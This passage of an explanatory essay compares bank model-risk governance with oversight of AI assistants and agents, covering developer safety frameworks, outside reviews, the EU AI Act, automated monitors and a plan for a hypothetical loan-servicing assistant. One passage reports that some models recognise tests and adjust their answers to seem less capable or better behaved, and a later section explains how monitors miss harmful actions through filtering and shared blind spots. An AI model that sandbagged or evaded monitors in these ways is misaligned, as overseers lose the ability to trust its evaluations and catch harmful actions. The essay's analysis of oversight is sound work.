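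Changes to settings are more likely to have a lasting effect, because rest doesn't reverse them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A user who writes such a rule on a busy afternoon may never see those requests again. Auto mode now suspends the broadest of these rules, so the classifier checks the commands they would have let through.

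A longer study could use planted errors, but these would have to be rare. If 50 reviewers of the better system each got two planted errors a month, the researchers would have 1,200 results after a year, enough to measure the average detection rate to within about three percentage points. But each reviewer would otherwise see only 0.4 real errors a month, so the planted ones would make errors six times as common and might keep reviewers more alert than usual. Anthropic mostly avoided this problem by recruiting more than a thousand people and showing each one a single dangerous command. Repeating that test on the same people after one year and three years, during their ordinary work, would show whether their attention had declined.

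## Whether AI developers and users have oversight rules that last

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. These policies are new compared with the American guidance on bank models, which lasted fifteen years, but they have already changed a good deal. They also cover systems that differ from bank models in important ways.

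### How an AI assistant differs from a scorecard

| | Bank scorecard | AI assistant built on a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Time between versions | Often several years | Often months |
| Who changes it | The bank | The supplier, sometimes without the bank noticing |
| Uses | One product and market | Almost anything a customer types |
| Outcome | Default, known after a year or two | No agreed outcome, but staff can check some answers at once |
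| Behaviour in tests | The same as in use | May differ if the system recognises the test |

The banking record probably overstates the risk of drift for learned models. OFHEO ran its stress test for six years with the same parameters. A supplier that released a new version every four months would have replaced the model eighteen times in that period, and each replacement would give the bank a reason to test again. Staff who run the same tests three times a year are also less likely to forget how to run them.

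But if a full validation takes three months, a bank needs 45 months of work to test the fifteen versions released in five years, compared with three months for a scorecard that it rebuilds once. The bank will be tempted to shorten its tests or rely on the supplier's.

The record may also overstate how long it takes to find a mistake. If an assistant tells a borrower that the next payment is $412, staff can check the figure the same day. They can't check advice such as whether to refinance that quickly, because reviewers may disagree about whether it was good and the bank may never learn how it turned out.

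In other ways, the record of bank scorecards gives too optimistic a picture, because a scorecard changes only when someone at the bank changes it, whereas a supplier can change a language model that its customers rely on. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a supplier's language model. The supplier upgrades the model and the strategy's returns shift, but no alert goes off because no single part of the system is broken.

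Approval also means less when customers choose how to use the model. Validators can check a car-loan scorecard on a sample of car loans, but no sample covers everything borrowers might ask an assistant.

A scorecard gives an applicant the same score whether or not a validator is watching. By contrast, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, leading AI models can often tell tests from real use, and some adjust their answers to seem less capable or better behaved. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

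The lessons about staff and budgets need the least adjustment, because a flat budget or a manager's fear of losing a customer can weaken the checks on any kind of model.

### What triggers a test, and who can stop a release

The three developers' frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not with everyday mistakes. The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with its later additions, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

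| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new assessment | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable public model | A new frontier model, or a large change in capability or in how people can use a model | Regular tests for signs that a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | An internal governance body |
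| After release | Regular risk reports that disclose changes in safeguards | Detection, investigation and reporting of serious incidents | Updates to the safety argument as tests and threats change |

OpenAI has shown that a trigger can work quickly. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. In a bank, by contrast, a finding about an important model can take months to reach anyone senior.

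The power to stop a release is weaker at AI developers than in a well-run bank, because the same executives are responsible for both the product's success and its safety. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, normally learn of a release decision afterwards. They have to approve it in advance only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models. This exception is sensible because business pressure makes that argument tempting.

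### How the commitments have changed

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

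The company dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It now commits to delaying if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

That could well happen. But every developer can make the same argument and loosen its rules by pointing to the others. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and might even release a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new document as clearer than the old one but too vague to be much of a commitment.

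In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old promise was permanent, but it is also a reason not to rely too much on the new promises.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all dropped or lengthened the fixed intervals between tests. OpenAI's first framework required tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubled, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic also began with three months, once finished its tests three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says the extension was meant to avoid rushed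 work. A bank that missed a deadline and then doubled the interval would have to expect questions from its supervisor, although better tests at longer intervals may well be an improvement.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time. Anthropic said the threats in question did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. That may be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the original standard.

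Other revisions made the rules stricter. In 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and began requiring its public risk reports to disclose every redaction. It also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company developed an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, meeting one of its public goals almost three months early. This is evidence that a company can keep a commitment, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

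Some of these promises now have legal backing. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices match that law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The accompanying *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had moved out of its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. A company can still revise its framework under these laws, but it is harder to do so without the public knowing.

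### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic has had particular trouble applying its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its models did so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer show how far the models were from the threshold. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

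Anthropic then revised the definition in April and again in July. The threshold now requires AI to plausibly double the overall pace of progress, and AI that only makes up for a slowdown in other sources doesn't meet it.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that on 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. The new definition therefore did not let Anthropic avoid the threshold for long, whereas JPMorgan's new model made its limit breach disappear at once.

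The practical effect is less clear. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. The company doesn't think its newest released model has crossed it, but calls that assessment uncertain. So it could announce that it had met the threshold without being required to get the review.

### What outside reviewers can see

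METR's reviews show how much depends on the terms of a review. One example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). Anthropic could veto its publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for the previous assessment, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

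Bank examiners also keep most of what they see secret. The bigger difference is that examiners can order a bank to stop using a model, while METR can only publish its disagreement and needs Anthropic's cooperation for the next review.

### Safety teams that closed

Banks lost much of their unwritten knowledge of models when experienced staff left, and AI companies have lost whole safety teams. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research.

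Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI, left in October 2024 to work more independently. OpenAI then divided his team among other teams. In February 2026 it also broke up a small team that explained and promoted its mission, and described the change as a routine reorganisation. That month Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions.

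OpenAI's explanation for closing the Superalignment team could be true, since safety researchers who work alongside product teams may notice problems sooner. But they may also report to managers who want to release the product, which is why banks separate validators from the business line. Some of the team's knowledge stayed in the field, because Leike went on to lead similar research at Anthropic.

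These cases don't show how quickly safety staff leave, because the companies don't publish turnover figures for these staff. Yearly figures on the number of safety staff, their average length of service and the number of releases they delayed would be much more informative than resignation letters.

### What the law requires after sale

The EU's AI Act sets firmer duties for systems it calls high-risk, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Suppliers must also track each system's performance for as long as it is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

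Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they think it may be dangerous. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the existing financial rules on internal governance.

None of this applies yet. The duties for uses such as credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will start on 2 August 2028. The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Even once the duties apply, the Act won't set a minimum number of reviewers or a test of whether they are paying attention.

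### How banks govern generative AI now

American banks mostly have to design their own controls for generative and agentic AI, because the 2026 guidance on models excludes both. Many financial firms, including most European banks, don't seem to have made much progress in developing such controls.

In a poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for AI agents. This evidence is weak because the respondents were LinkedIn volunteers. Regulatory filings provide more useful evidence. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. Some of the others may have a policy they didn't mention, and the result may not apply to banks.

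Banks that do govern AI agents can adapt much of their existing oversight. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) propose keeping the inventory, risk tiers, independent validation, ongoing monitoring and three lines of defence. Instead of holding capital against losses, banks would limit what an agent can do, because capital doesn't prevent or undo a harmful action.

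### Software that watches software

Automated monitoring is an obvious remedy for tired reviewers, since software can check every record equally thoroughly. It is already the main form of oversight for AI agents inside AI companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

Anthropic published figures on its own monitoring in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were working inside the company at any time, according to a Chinese news report (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). They made more than a billion decisions that August. Software checked each action before it happened and blocked about 0.002% of the decisions, or roughly 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers after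 filtering and a first review.

The filter is necessary because people could not read 100,000 transcripts a week with any care, but it also makes the reviewers' workload a poor measure of how many real problems there were. If staff also read a random 300 of the discarded transcripts each week and found no real problems, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of that week's discarded transcripts contained one, which could still mean 1,000 missed cases a week. A full year of such samples with no real problems would lower that limit to about 20 a week.

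A monitor also needs revalidation. If it learned to recognise the mistakes of one version of a model, it may miss those of the next, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. The monitor's supplier may also change it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring methods are new and their limits poorly understood.

A harder problem is that a monitor may share the faults of the system it monitors, especially if the developer built both from the same model. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% get past both, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot reduce the figure below 5%.

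Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about the whole financial system. If many firms' agents depend on the same model, a fault in that model affects all of them at once, and adding agents or monitors doesn't remove the shared risk. They also argue that monitoring can't substitute for prevention when an action is irreversible. This assumes that review can't catch such an action in time, which is reasonable for an instant payment but not for one that the bank holds overnight.

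The best response is to use monitors from different suppliers and have outsiders test them. monika_j and Hobbhahn suggest that evaluators working inside the developer should check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use, would detect a serious incident, and can be trusted. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has a stake in this kind of work, having announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Claude, which may be useful but is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

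### A five-year plan for a loan-servicing assistant

A hypothetical bank wants an AI assistant to answer borrowers' questions about balances, payment dates and help for people in financial difficulty. The bank expects 50,000 conversations a month. The assistant can't change what anyone owes, but it can move a payment date by up to 14 days, and staff can reverse that change. In tests before approval, 2% of conversations contained a mistake that mattered to the customer.

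The head of loan servicing owns the assistant. The deputy comes from the risk function, has the authority to switch it off, and doesn't depend on the owner for pay or promotion. The bank never replaces both in the same year. The owner and deputy keep a record of every known weakness and the reason for every restriction.

For the outcome sample, staff check 400 random conversations each month against account records and the bank's written policies, including ones that no monitor flagged. At the original error rate, they should find eight with mistakes. Finding fifteen or more triggers a retest. If the error rate hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger a retest in about 1.6% of months, or roughly once in five years. If the error rate doubles, the sample has a 64% chance of triggering a retest within one month and an 87% chance within two.

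The bank also retests the assistant after any change to the supplier's model, the assistant's instructions or the actions it can take, and at least every six months. The contract requires the supplier to give 60 days' notice of a new version and lets the bank keep the old one during that period. Each retest includes a fixed set of questions, so that the bank can compare versions, and new questions from recent conversations that the supplier can't have seen.

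A monitor from another supplier reads every conversation. Staff have time to review 1,500 alerts a month, at ten minutes each. If alerts exceed that number for two months, the bank must hire reviewers or restrict the assistant's work. The bank can raise the alert threshold only with the deputy's consent, after staff have read 200 of the alerts the change would drop.

Every month the deputy plants ten conversations in the reviewers' queue, each with a known mistake copied from a real failure. If reviewers catch 80% of the 120 planted in a year, the bank knows their detection rate to within about seven percentage points. The deputy tests the monitor with the same mistakes.

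Once a year, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the supplier choose their own sample and recalculate the error rate. They also check whether the bank fixed the faults listed in the last report, and send their findings directly to the board.

The work takes about 350 hours a month, or two and a half full-time jobs: 67 hours for the sample, 250 for alerts and 30 for retests. The retest figure assumes fifteen versions in five years and 120 hours for each. At $50 an hour, the work costs about 35 cents per conversation, not counting the monitor, the outside review and spare phone staff. The bank should set the budget per conversation so that it grows with the assistant's use, unlike TD Bank's flat budget.

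| Year | Main task | Protection against decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant only answers questions; it can move payment dates if the error rate stays at 2% or below | Outside review after six months |
| 2 | Test the effect of new versions and products | The deputy becomes owner and trains a new deputy |
| 3 | Repeat the full validation | A validator new to the assistant works from the documents alone |
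| 4 | Compare reviewers' detection of planted errors with the first year | A different outside reviewer; the deputy takes over again |
| 5 | Decide whether to keep, replace or retire the assistant | Approval expires unless the risk function renews it |

Any manager on duty can switch the assistant off without asking permission. They must do so if it takes an unauthorised action, if the supplier changes the model without notice, or if the monthly sample contains 30 or more conversations with mistakes, which would almost never happen unless the error rate had more than doubled. The deputy and a validator must both agree before the assistant restarts.

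The bank also needs staff who can take over when the assistant is switched off. Staff therefore always handle a tenth of all conversations, and the bank practises by switching the assistant off for one working day each quarter and bringing in trained staff from other departments. If the bank cut this reserve to save money, switching the assistant off would leave thousands of borrowers without an answer, so a manager with good reason to do it would probably wait.
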